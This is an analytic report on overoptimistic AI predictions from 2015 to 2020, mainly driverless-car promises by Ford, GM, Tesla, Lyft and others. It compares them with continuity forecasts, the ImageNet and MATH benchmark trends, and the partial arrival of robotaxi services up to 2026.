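# Overoptimistic AI predictions of 2015 to 2020: self-driving cars, radiology and IBM Watson

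## The three predictions and what a continuity forecast is

Between 2015 and 2020, company executives, scientists and journalists made three well-known predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), none of which came true on time. The first was that cars would drive themselves, with nobody at the wheel, by about 2020. The second was that software would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, within five to ten years. The third was that Watson, a question-answering computer from IBM, would transform cancer treatment.

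By contrast, forecasters underestimated the progress of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2021 a contest asked superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions) to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They expected a top score of about 13 percent by June 2022, but the best model got 50 percent (Ajeya 2023, *Language models surprised us*).

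Forecasters who assumed gradual progress did badly on language models, but the same assumption would have led them to doubt, correctly, that driverless cars would arrive by 2020, that AI would replace radiologists and that Watson would succeed in oncology. People who argue about the future of AI tend to cite only one of these records. Both kinds of error can turn up in one survey. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. According to Ajeya, progress in games and robotics was then slower than the experts expected, and progress in language was faster.

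Neither record alone is enough to determine whether forecasts that assumed gradual, continuous progress were sound on average. The answer also depends on what counts as such a forecast and what exactly each prediction was about.

### Where the three fields stood around 2015

The excitement about using AI on medical images grew out of deep learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes models with several processing layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a more abstract representation. In a photograph, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. A procedure called backpropagation works out how to adjust the model's internal settings after each mistake.

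Deep learning proved itself in an annual contest, the ImageNet challenge. Every team received the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers then tested the teams' programs on new photographs. A program could offer five labels for each picture and failed only if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes 2012 as a turning point. That year a deep network from the University of Toronto, with 60 million adjustable parameters, failed on 16.4 percent of the pictures, while the runner-up, which used older methods, failed on 26.2 percent. One of the three Toronto researchers was Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.

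Nearly everyone in the contest switched to deep networks within two years. The winning error rates in the table come from the organisers' paper up to 2013 and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for 2014 and 2015.

| Year | Winning error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |

The textbook gives a trained human's error rate on the same task as about 5 percent, so by 2015 software had overtaken people on this test. But the test used pictures of things like dog breeds and container ships, which are different from hospital X-rays. A radiologist also does more with an X-ray than pick a label from a list.

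Google's car project was already on public roads. Its director, Urmson (2015), reported in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* that the fleet had driven nearly a million autonomous miles and was adding about 10,000 a week. The new prototypes had a top speed of 25 miles per hour and carried safety drivers, who could take over with a removable steering wheel and pedals. Urmson's forecast was modest. He hoped to run small pilot programmes "in the coming years" and gave no date.

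That autumn Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through residential streets in Austin, Texas, in a car with no test driver. Waymo (2023), the company that Google's project became, dates the ride to 20 October 2015 and counts it as the first of its kind. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), written by a colleague who watched from the pavement, reports that the car handled four-way stops, a school bus and left turns across traffic. It also reports that the fleet drove another million miles with test drivers in the months after the ride. The company had shown that the car could make one trip alone, but had not yet decided to let its cars do so routinely.

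Watson became famous earlier, in February 2011, when it played *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues in everyday language, against the show's two best-known champions. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, hundreds of algorithms analysed each clue at the same time and proposed answers. The more algorithms that independently reached the same answer, the higher Watson's confidence score, and Watson buzzed in only if the score was high enough. The process took about three seconds. Watson could still make bad mistakes, such as answering Toronto when asked for a US city with two airports that had Second World War names.

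IBM hoped to sell Watson's technology to hospitals and call centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011). Two years later IBM announced a first commercial use, in decisions about lung cancer treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. This was a large step from a quiz, because a quiz clue has one right answer that is already written down, while a cancer doctor often has to choose between several defensible treatments for a patient whom no reference book describes.

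### Two kinds of continuity forecast

A continuity forecast is a forecast that the coming years will resemble the recent past, with no sudden jump in what AI does. The term covers two methods, which weather forecasters call persistence and trends. Eastern Illinois University's *Weather Forecasting* sums up persistence as "Today equals tomorrow". The trends method extends the latest change. A weather column in the MIT student newspaper gives the example that if today is warmer than yesterday, tomorrow will be warmer still (The Tech's *Persistence Presents Problems* (2007)). If yesterday's high was 14 degrees and today's is 17, the forecast for tomorrow is 17 by persistence and 20 by trend.

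Forecasts about AI divide in the same way. A no-change forecast, the strict kind of continuity forecast, is a forecast that a predicted event will not happen by its predicted date. A trend forecast extends the recent rate of improvement. A no-change forecast always has a deadline, so someone who doubts that driverless taxis will arrive by 2020 need not doubt that they will arrive by 2035.

The ImageNet figures show that a no-change forecast and a trend forecast can give opposite answers about the same technology. At the end of 2014, the best program had an error rate of 6.7 percent, and the trained human's was 5 percent. A forecaster who expected no change would have said that no program would beat the human in 2015. A forecaster who extended the trend would have said that one would. The rate had just fallen by 5 points, and another 5-point fall would bring it to 1.7 percent. The trend can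 also be extended as a proportion. The 2014 rate was about 57 percent of the 2013 rate, and 57 percent of 6.7 is 3.8. The actual rate in 2015 was 3.57 percent. Both trend forecasts got the event right, but their numbers were quite different, so a forecaster using a trend also has to specify whether to extend it in points or as a proportion.

A forecaster at the end of 2011 would have seen the winning error rate fall from 28.2 to 25.8 percent in a year. Assuming no change gives a forecast of 25.8 percent for 2012, and extending the trend gives 23.4 percent. The actual result was 16.4 percent. Both forecasts were too high because deep learning arrived, and neither method allows for the arrival of a new technique.

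For driverless cars, extending the trend and forecasting no change gave very different predictions. On his three rides with Google, Mahan sat in the driver's seat with a trained test driver beside him and a police escort in 2012, rode in a closed parking lot in 2014, and rode alone in ordinary traffic in 2015. Anyone who extended that series would have expected paying passengers within a few years, which is close to what the enthusiasts were promising. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* quotes a 2015 headline from the British newspaper *The Observer*: "From 2020 you will become a permanent back-seat driver". The doubters who were right about 2020 had forecast no change.

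Some of the overoptimism of 2015 to 2020 can be explained as trend forecasting on the wrong quantity. Test miles were rising and error rates were falling quickly, and it was natural to assume that deployment in taxis and hospital departments would follow at the same pace. This complicates the usual story, in which bold forecasters expected jumps and sober ones expected continuity.

### What a prediction can be about

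Take the sentence "By 2021 AI will replace radiologists." It can mean at least four things, and each one needs different evidence.

- Capability, or what a system can do in a test or demonstration: "By 2021 a program will detect pneumonia on a test set of chest X-rays as accurately as radiologists do."
- A product on sale: "By 2021 a hospital will be able to buy a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays."
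- Deployment, or how widely a system is used in ordinary conditions: "By 2021 most hospitals will run such a program on their patients' chest X-rays every day."
- Displacement, or the loss of human jobs or roles to a system: "By 2021 hospitals will employ fewer radiologists than in 2016, because programs read the X-rays."

Years can pass between one step and the next, and the sequence can stop at any point. A hospital may buy a program and hardly use it, or use it daily without reducing its radiologists' work. After losing to Watson, Ken Jennings joked that quiz contestant might be the first job it made redundant, but *Jeopardy!* still has human contestants.

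A forecaster can therefore hold a trend forecast about capability and a no-change forecast about displacement without contradicting herself. She may expect software to match radiologists on test images by 2021 and still expect hospitals to be hiring radiologists that year. If both forecasts come true, it makes no sense to ask whether she was too optimistic or too cautious about AI in radiology.

The superforecasters underestimated how well AI systems would score on MATH, a benchmark made up of a fixed set of test questions. That result is about capability, whereas the promises about cars, radiologists and cancer care were mostly about deployment and displacement. Some of the contrast between the two records may come from this difference and have little to do with language, driving or medicine. Ajeya makes a related point in asking for forecasts of what language models will do "in the real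 world, not just on benchmarks".

### Resolution and the levels of driving

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a stated criterion, whether it came true. Benchmarks make this fairly easy, since a forecaster can name a score and a date, but loose wording still causes trouble. The computer science undergraduates who tried the MATH benchmark scored from 40 to 90 percent, so a prediction that AI would "match humans" on it could come true at very different scores, depending on which student was the comparison.

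The problem is worse for cars, because "self-driving" has several meanings. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale of driving automation the industry uses, avoids the term. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists three things people mean by it: that no driver is present, that no user is driving, or that a system is doing some part of the driving. Under the loosest meaning, a car that automatically keeps its distance from the one in front counts as self-driving.

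SAE's own scale runs from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2 a human does at least part of the driving or supervises it throughout. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. The two levels that matter most for the predictions of 2015 to 2020 lie above that:

- At Level 4 the system does all the driving and deals with its own failures, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop. No human needs to watch or step in, but the system works only within set limits, such as certain streets, speeds or kinds of weather.
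- At Level 5 those limits disappear. The car can go anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that an ordinarily skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It does not have to be superhuman, and in a white-out snowstorm it may pull over and wait.

A Level 4 rating means little unless the vehicle's operating limits are also given. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades. A taxi that can drive anywhere in a city, even in the rain, is also Level 4 if it cannot drive outside the city.

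For taxis, the stricter term "driverless" describes a service that offers paid rides with no human in the vehicle who can drive it. Remote staff may still advise the car, which SAE's standard also allows, since it includes a remote assistant among the human roles at Levels 4 and 5.

Suppose someone predicted in early 2015 that there would be "driverless cars on public roads by 2020". If one ride is enough, Mahan's trip fulfilled the prediction in October 2015, more than four years early. If the prediction requires a driverless service, the answer depends on what companies were offering by the end of 2020, and to whom. If it requires Level 5, it is much harder to fulfill. Someone who chooses the criterion after seeing the outcome can therefore judge the prediction either right or wrong.

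A fair answer to the question about continuity forecasts needs the following steps, in this order:

1. Establish what companies and their leaders promised about driverless cars for 2017 to 2021, and check it against what arrived, both by the deadline and later.
2. Do the same for the replacement of radiologists, keeping test results apart from jobs.
3. Compare IBM's claims for Watson in cancer care with what hospitals found.
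4. Find out what cautious forecasters said in those years. A bold prediction that fails earns no credit for a sceptic who never made a forecast.
5. Measure how far forecasts about language models fell short.
6. Put the two kinds of error on one scale, since a missed date and a missed test score are not directly comparable.
7. Test how much the average moves when the choice of forecasts changes, and only then give a verdict.

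## Driverless cars: what was promised for 2017 to 2021 and by whom

Companies made most of the well-known promises about driverless cars between late 2015 and late 2017, with target dates from 2017 to 2021. The promised cars differed widely. For example, Ford described a taxi with no steering wheel, while Toyota described a car that could drive itself on a motorway with its owner on board and ready to help. Newspapers called both self-driving, so the wording of each promise matters as much as its date.

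### Taxi fleets: Ford, General Motors and Lyft

Ford announced an unusually precise plan on 16 August 2016. It intended to put a "high-volume, fully autonomous" Level 4 vehicle into commercial use in 2021, according to the press release in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). The vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals and would be used for a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. Ford did not say within what limits the car would operate. Sales to consumers would come later, according to Durbin's *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016).

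Ford had also given up on a gradual route and decided to skip Level 3, because its technical chief, Raj Nair, saw the handover between system and driver as that level's weak point. At the time, Ford was expanding its test fleet to about 30 cars. Its chief executive, Mark Fields, repeated the 2021 goal the following January, according to *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021* (Lui, 2017).

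General Motors (GM) chose an earlier date, telling investors on 30 November 2017 that it would launch fleets of robotaxis, or taxis with no human driver, in several dense cities in 2019. Its president, Dan Ammann, said that "if we continue on our current rate of change", GM would be ready for large-scale deployment "in the most complex environments" that year (Insurance Journal, *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019*, 2017). He added that the timing of removing the driver would depend on safety.

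Ammann's argument extrapolates a trend, which requires knowing how fast the cars were improving and what standard they had to reach. He gave neither in his statement. Two days before the investor call, GM had given reporters their first look at the cars in San Francisco. The cars coped with busy streets but had trouble with double-parked vehicles and traffic cones.

GM had a great deal to gain if investors believed its predictions. Ammann told investors that one self-driving car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary car. The finance chief said the taxi business might become larger than GM's existing business. GM's share price had recently surged as investors bet on these plans, although the company's profit still came from trucks and SUVs.

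John Zimmer, co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made a much broader prediction in his essay *Lyft Co-Founder*, which Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, dates to 18 September 2016. He wrote that within five years most Lyft rides in the United States would be in fully autonomous cars, and that by 2025 private car ownership would all but end in major American cities.

Zimmer supported the second claim by citing the fall in the share of Americans aged 20 to 24 with a driving licence, from 92 percent in 1983 to 77 percent in 2014. That is a loss of about half a point a year, and at the same pace the share would still be about 72 percent in 2025. The sudden change he forecast depended instead on his assumption that autonomous rides would soon cost less than owning a car.

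Zimmer also used his essay to promote Lyft. Musk had suggested that car owners would rent out their self-driving cars to strangers. Zimmer replied that a fleet managed by Lyft would be cleaner, more reliable and easier to scale. Both men expected driverless cars to arrive, but they disagreed about who would own them.

### Baidu's moving date

Baidu, China's largest search company, announced its plans for driverless cars on 14 December 2015. Caixin's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015) reported that the company would offer the public rides by the end of 2018 and start mass production by the end of 2020. The Star (2015) reported instead that the vehicles would be self-driving buses, and that a passenger car developed with BMW "may" follow into mass production within five years. Gizmodo gave a third version in 2021, writing that a Baidu executive, Wang Jin,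 had promised to sell driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020.

The versions have very different requirements. A bus on a fixed loop could meet the second, but the third requires a car that private buyers can own.

Baidu's dates also moved. In September 2016 Fortune (2016) quoted a Baidu executive who gave the same intervals as nine months earlier, three years to a commercial vehicle and five to mass production, so the deadline for mass production had slipped from 2020 to 2021. In March 2018 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said fully autonomous vehicles might need another three to five years to reach highways and urban roads, according to China Services Info (2018). That meant 2021 to 2023, so the target was about as far away as it had been 27 months earlier. China's industry minister had recently estimated eight to ten years for large-scale commercial use, and Li said Baidu might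 beat that.

### Tesla

In July 2015, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was "almost ready" to make its cars go driverless on main roads (BBC, 2015). Autopilot, which Tesla released that October, only assisted drivers, and Musk warned them to keep a hand on the wheel.

He gave his first easily checked date a year later. On a press call on 19 October 2016, he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without the driver needing to touch the wheel once, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2016). That month Tesla also began to sell "Full Self-Driving Capability", an option the software could not yet deliver, for $3,000 on top of $5,000 for an improved Autopilot, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk on Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2019).

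A single successful trip would have fulfilled the promise. In a 2017 TED talk, Musk narrowed the date to "November or December of this year", according to BGR's *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself*. The year ended without the trip, and Tesla then moved it to the first half of 2018 because the code was not ready, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tesla to Launch Cross-Country Road Trip in Self Driving Car*. In February 2018 Musk said the company could do it in three months, or six at most. Deccan Chronicle's chronology, which runs to April 2019, includes no such drive.

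Musk made his best-known promise on 22 April 2019, at an event for investors. "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road", he said, as quoted by Big Think. He acknowledged that regulators would not approve them everywhere. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reports that he also promised a million cars with "full self-driving". A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a driver, but a car with full self-driving, as Musk had defined the term that February, might be "feature complete" and still require a human to supervise it. Under this looser promise, Tesla could have claimed success by sending an update to cars that people already owned.

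At the same event, Musk also predicted that Tesla robotaxis would operate without drivers in some US markets in 2020. He told the audience that buying any other make was "financially insane" because only Tesla had the full set of self-driving hardware. He said owners would be able to earn money by sending their cars out as taxis. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* reports that Tesla would take 25 to 30 percent of the revenue. Asked about some of the earnings figures, Musk said, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there."

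### How headlines enlarged the claims

On 6 October 2015, Toyota announced that it aimed to launch products for automated driving on motorways only "by around 2020" (Toyota, 2015). They would be based on Highway Teammate, a modified Lexus it was testing on a Tokyo expressway. Once the driver had passed the toll gate, entered the on-ramp and switched the system on, the car merged, kept its distance, changed lanes and left by the correct exit. Toyota compared car and driver to close friends who watch over each other.

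Two days later an Irish technology site ran the story under the headline *Toyota to mass produce self-driving car by 2020* (TechCentral.ie, 2015). IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota Becomes Largest Car Company to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads* described a company that wanted to assist drivers, not replace them, despite the word "driverless" in the headline. The BBC was more careful and noted that Toyota had not said whether it would offer cars suitable for city streets.

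Toyota's actual goal was about as much as the industry could achieve. In October 2018 Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot, which guided a car from a motorway's on-ramp to its off-ramp while the driver supervised. Toyota had shown a similar system in 2015, intended for products around 2020.

Nissan's case is similar but its own choice of words did more of the damage. In August 2013 Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready with "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020". The phrase "Autonomous Drive" was a brand name that corresponded to no level on SAE's scale. One news report, *Nissan to have self-driving car on market in 2020* (2013), understood it to mean that the car's computer would be fully in charge. Eleven months later Nissan (2014) explained that drivers would remain in control and "at the wheel", unlike in the completely self-driving vehicles that others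 were testing. It gave a ladder of functions:

- by the end of 2016, driving in motorway traffic jams, and automated parking
- in 2018, changing lanes on motorways
- before the end of the decade, crossing city junctions without the driver's intervention

In January 2016 the Renault-Nissan Alliance (2016) promised more than ten vehicles "with autonomous drive technology" through 2020. The German broadcaster DW headlined its report *Renault-Nissan to launch 10 self-driving vehicles* (DW, 2016). Someone who read only the headlines of 2013 and 2016 would have expected a driverless car, although Nissan had ruled that out in between.

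The press also made its own forecasts. Business Insider announced in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. Piper's *In the age of AI advances, self-driving cars turned out to be* (2020) quotes this headline alongside *The Observer*'s promise of permanent back-seat driving. Gizmodo points out that Business Insider did not expect all 10 million to be fully autonomous. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* (2020) omits this qualification. It recalls the 10 million cars as "beep-beeping down America's roads" and also cites a forecast that a quarter of the American fleet would be fully autonomous by 2030.

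According to Hagerty, people who used such numbers argued that each new technology spreads faster than the one before. They said smartphones had spread faster than early mobile phones, which had spread faster than personal computers, and driverless cars would spread faster still. This is also a trend forecast, but a trend in the speed of adoption can't be used to predict when the product will exist.

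Later critics have also sometimes exaggerated the predictions. Piper's Vox article groups Toyota and Honda with GM and Waymo as companies that said they would be making self-driving cars by 2020. But Gizmodo describes Honda's target as a Level 3 car, in which a person must be ready to take over. Counting such claims as failed promises of driverless cars makes the record of 2015 to 2020 look worse than it was.

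### What governments said

Most lists of failed predictions include forecasts from two governments, and the wording of both is a problem. Anthony Foxx, the US Transportation Secretary, "declared in 2016 that we'd have fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021", according to the blog post *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021). The post paraphrases Foxx and cites no speech or interview. "Everywhere" could mean in every state or on every road, which would be Level 5. Because the forecast is secondhand and ambiguous, it is poor evidence of what Foxx believed.

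In its November 2017 Budget, the UK government said it wanted to see fully self-driving cars, with no human operator, on British roads by 2021. It specified the kind of vehicle clearly, but it was stating an aim and gave no probability of achieving it. The government wanted companies to develop and test their cars in Britain, though it was not selling any itself.

### The withdrawals, 2018 to 2021

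In March 2018 one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Arizona (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The dates of the promises do not fit very well with the common view that this crash ended the optimism. Musk promised a million robotaxis thirteen months after the crash, and GM took sixteen months to publicly drop its 2019 launch.

GM began to retreat in April 2019, when its chief executive, Mary Barra, declined to repeat the target. On 24 July Ammann, who by then ran GM's self-driving unit, Cruise, announced that the cars needed more testing and gave no new date. Cruise had raised $7.25 billion in the previous year, as White reported in *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (2019). Ammann wrote that the motto "move fast and break things" did not suit safety systems. But he told the Los Angeles Times that there was "a clear line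 of sight" to regulatory approval and a launch in San Francisco.

Regulation does not explain much of the delay, though regulators may deserve some of the blame. The US Department of Transportation had delayed action for more than a year on GM's request to use cars without steering wheels. But a company can run a driverless taxi that has a steering wheel, and Ammann himself gave testing as the reason for the delay. At Tesla, Musk's three-stage description from February 2019 put regulatory approval last, after the software had stopped needing supervision.

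Ford also became more cautious in 2019. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", said Jim Hackett, who had succeeded Fields as chief executive. Bryan Salesky, the head of Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, wrote that the 2021 car would run only in a specific part of a city, with a cap on its speed, and would not be for sale. Autocar treated this as a retreat. The plan was more limited than the headlines had suggested, but Ford's 2016 announcement had already specified Level 4 and a ride service, so the limits on area were compatible with it. Ford's promise of high volume was harder to reconcile with Salesky's plan.

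Other companies followed. In November 2019 Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz's parent company Daimler, announced a "reality check" on self-driving cars. Making them safe had proved harder than the company expected, and he questioned how much money they would earn. His predecessor had said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had been keeping a list of such predictions since March 2017, and he quotes a report of the Daimler announcement in his review of 1 January 2020 (Brooks 2020). By the date of that review, none of the predictions had come true, and company executives had pushed back several of the remaining dates.

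The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft sold their driverless units. Uber began carrying passengers around Pittsburgh in test cars in September 2016, and in November 2017 it planned to buy up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos between 2019 and 2021. In December 2020 it sold the unit to a competitor, Aurora, as part of an effort to become profitable. Lyft sold its unit to Woven Planet, a subsidiary of Toyota, in April 2021. Pushing Pixels' *Hindsight 2021* (2021) discusses the Lyft sale alongside Zimmer's essay, whose five-year forecast was due to end five months after the sale.

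The sales show that Uber and Lyft no longer expected driverless cars to become profitable soon enough to justify the cost of developing them alone. They do not prove that the technology failed, since Aurora and Toyota were willing to buy it.

Engineers gave a fairly consistent explanation for the delays. Nick Rogers, head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, told Autocar that a car could get 80 percent of the way very quickly, but that the only acceptable number of accidents once the car was in charge was zero. *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* compares the problem to a football field on which each ten-yard stretch is twice as long as the one before, so that the last is 5,120 yards long. A team that had crossed nine of the ten stretches would have covered 5,110 of 10,230 yards, just under half the distance, while believing it was 90 percent done.

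Nobody measured the doubling, which is an illustration, but it shows the weakness in Ammann's reasoning. A steady rate of progress is a poor guide to the arrival date if the remaining work is getting harder.

### What had arrived at each deadline

The table lists the main promises by date. The last column gives the result at the speaker's own deadline, a stricter test than whether the promise was ever met.

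| Speaker and date | What was to exist | Where | By when | Selling something? | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several "Autonomous Drive" models | Not specified | 2020 | Yes, cars | Too vague |
| Toyota, October 2015 | Products for automated motorway driving | Motorways | "Around 2020" | Yes, cars | Too vague |
| Baidu, December 2015 | Public rides, then mass production | Not specified | End of 2018, end of 2020 | Yes, vehicles and software | Mass production of driverless cars missed; rides too vague |
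| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume Level 4 ride-hailing car, no wheel or pedals | Not specified | 2021 | Yes, cars and rides | Missed |
| Zimmer (Lyft), September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | United States | September 2021 | Yes, rides | Missed |
| Zimmer (Lyft), September 2016 | Near-end of private car ownership | Major US cities | 2025 | Yes, rides | Missed |
| Musk (Tesla), October 2016 | One trip with no touch of the wheel | Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Yes, cars and a $3,000 option | Missed |
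| Foxx, 2016 (second hand) | Fully autonomous cars | "Everywhere" | 2021 | No | Too vague |
| Business Insider, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars | "On the road" | 2020 | No car, but it wanted readers | Too vague |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | Not specified | 2020 | Yes, cars | Partly met, three months late |
| UK government, November 2017 | Cars with no human operator | UK roads | 2021 | No, but it wanted investment | Missed |
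| Waymo, November 2017 | Self-driving taxi service | Suburban Phoenix | Within months | Yes, rides | Partly met, late and for few riders |
| GM, November 2017 | Large robotaxi fleets | Several dense cities | 2019 | Yes, rides, and shares to investors | Missed |
| Musk (Tesla), April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | Some US markets | 2020 | Yes, cars, and shares to investors | Missed |

Eight of the fourteen predictions failed outright, if Baidu's is judged by its mass-production half, and none of the eight came close. GM had no driverless fleet in any city at the end of 2019. Tesla had promised a million robotaxis and had none at the end of 2020. Hagerty found that no car on sale in early 2020 could drive itself without human involvement.

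Waymo's promise is the hardest of the fourteen to judge. In November 2017 it announced that a taxi service near Phoenix would carry its first passengers within months. In July 2019 its paid rides still had a human attendant ready to take the wheel. Later that year it began sending cars with nobody at the wheel to a few hundred pre-approved people in the suburb of Chandler. By the end of 2019 the service as a whole had about 1,500 monthly users and had given some 100,000 rides.

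Brooks declined to call this a driverless taxi service, because a remote human safety driver watched over every ride and the cars did not run in the rain. A service can count as driverless if its remote staff only advise the car, so the answer depends on whether these staff could do more than that. The service was small and expanded only after 2020.

Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and it narrowly missed that target, releasing a version of the Legend saloon in March 2021. Honda had promised only a car that could hand control back to its driver, and Waymo only a service in one suburban area. Ford had also accepted limits, but it promised a high-volume vehicle with no controls for a human.

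The four vague promises fail as forecasts for a different reason, which is that they could not be proved wrong. Gizmodo counted Toyota's as broken in 2021, but "around 2020" sets no exact deadline, and the announcement did not say how much the driver would have to do. Nissan promised to "be ready", so Hagerty's count of zero refutes only the headline version of that promise. Business Insider's figure of 10 million might have been right if it included cars that kept their lane and distance while a driver supervised. Otherwise, it was too high by 10 million.

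The eight failed forecasts are also weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the companies were listening to each other. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote in 2019 that carmakers had heard "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs awaiting disruption, and that this had worn their leaders down. Ford, GM and Lyft were partly repeating one belief that came from Silicon Valley and that their investors wanted to hear.

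A forecaster who had said "not by that date" would have been right about all eight. She would also have been right about Honda, which was three months late, and about Waymo if "within months" meant a car with nobody at the wheel.

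## Driverless cars since 2020: a late and partial arrival

In October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix to anyone who downloaded its app. Until then, only a few hundred approved people could take such rides. The service began shortly before the end of the year by which many forecasters had expected driverless cars. It covered only a small part of the Phoenix metropolitan area.

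### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, GM's self-driving unit, was the next to charge for such rides. California let it do so in San Francisco in June 2022, at first only at night and in part of the city. GM's target had been 2019.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after one, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

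Many smaller developers gave up as well. According to a California Assembly analysis, 36 companies hold a permit to test self-driving cars in the state with a driver on board, down from a peak of 58. Only Waymo has a permit to run a driverless service there.

### How large Waymo has become

Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months, according to a company announcement reported in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The company's target was a million a week by the end of 2026. The trend, projected forward from March, would have passed that target early and reached about 1.15 million by November. In mid-November the company still put the figure at more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

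California publishes more exact figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The monthly total was a record and 50 percent higher than a year earlier, but the weekly rate was only about 8 percent above the spring's best. Third-quarter rides totaled 4.08 million, 3 percent fewer than in the second quarter.

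Waymo's service spread to new cities faster than its ridership grew. It was in ten cities in March, and in September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In November, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) put the number of metropolitan areas at 15. The same week, CNN counted 13 operating areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), so the total depends on where one city's service ends and the next begins.

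Waymo does not publish its fleet size, but it has to tell the federal government how many cars a recall covers. A recall of its whole driverless fleet in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), up from about 3,000 in December 2025. Most of the cars are in three cities. Bloomberg estimates that there are more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

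If Waymo was still giving close to half a million rides a week in November, its average car was giving about 16 rides a day, down from about 24 when the fleet had 3,000 cars. The service is also tiny compared with Uber, which provides more than a million passenger trips an hour worldwide and so takes about half an hour to provide as many rides as Waymo does in a week.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

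Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee monitoring each car from inside. It aimed to remove these monitors by the end of 2025. According to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, it gave its first rides there without a monitor early in 2026, although a second Tesla appeared to be following the taxi in at least one video. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the monitors seem to have left the whole Austin fleet only by August.

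By mid-November Tesla's robotaxi service ran in five Texas cities, three Florida cities and, with a human supervisor, the San Francisco area. International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reports about 1,307 Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas. Two weeks later Tesla board member Kimbal Musk claimed there were about 700 in Austin and 1,000 in Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026). Even the higher total, about 1,700, is less than 0.2% of the million that Elon Musk had promised for 2020.

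Amazon's Zoox builds a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. In the spring of 2026, Liberal.gr still listed it among the companies that planned to start charging fares that year, so it did not yet count as a driverless service.

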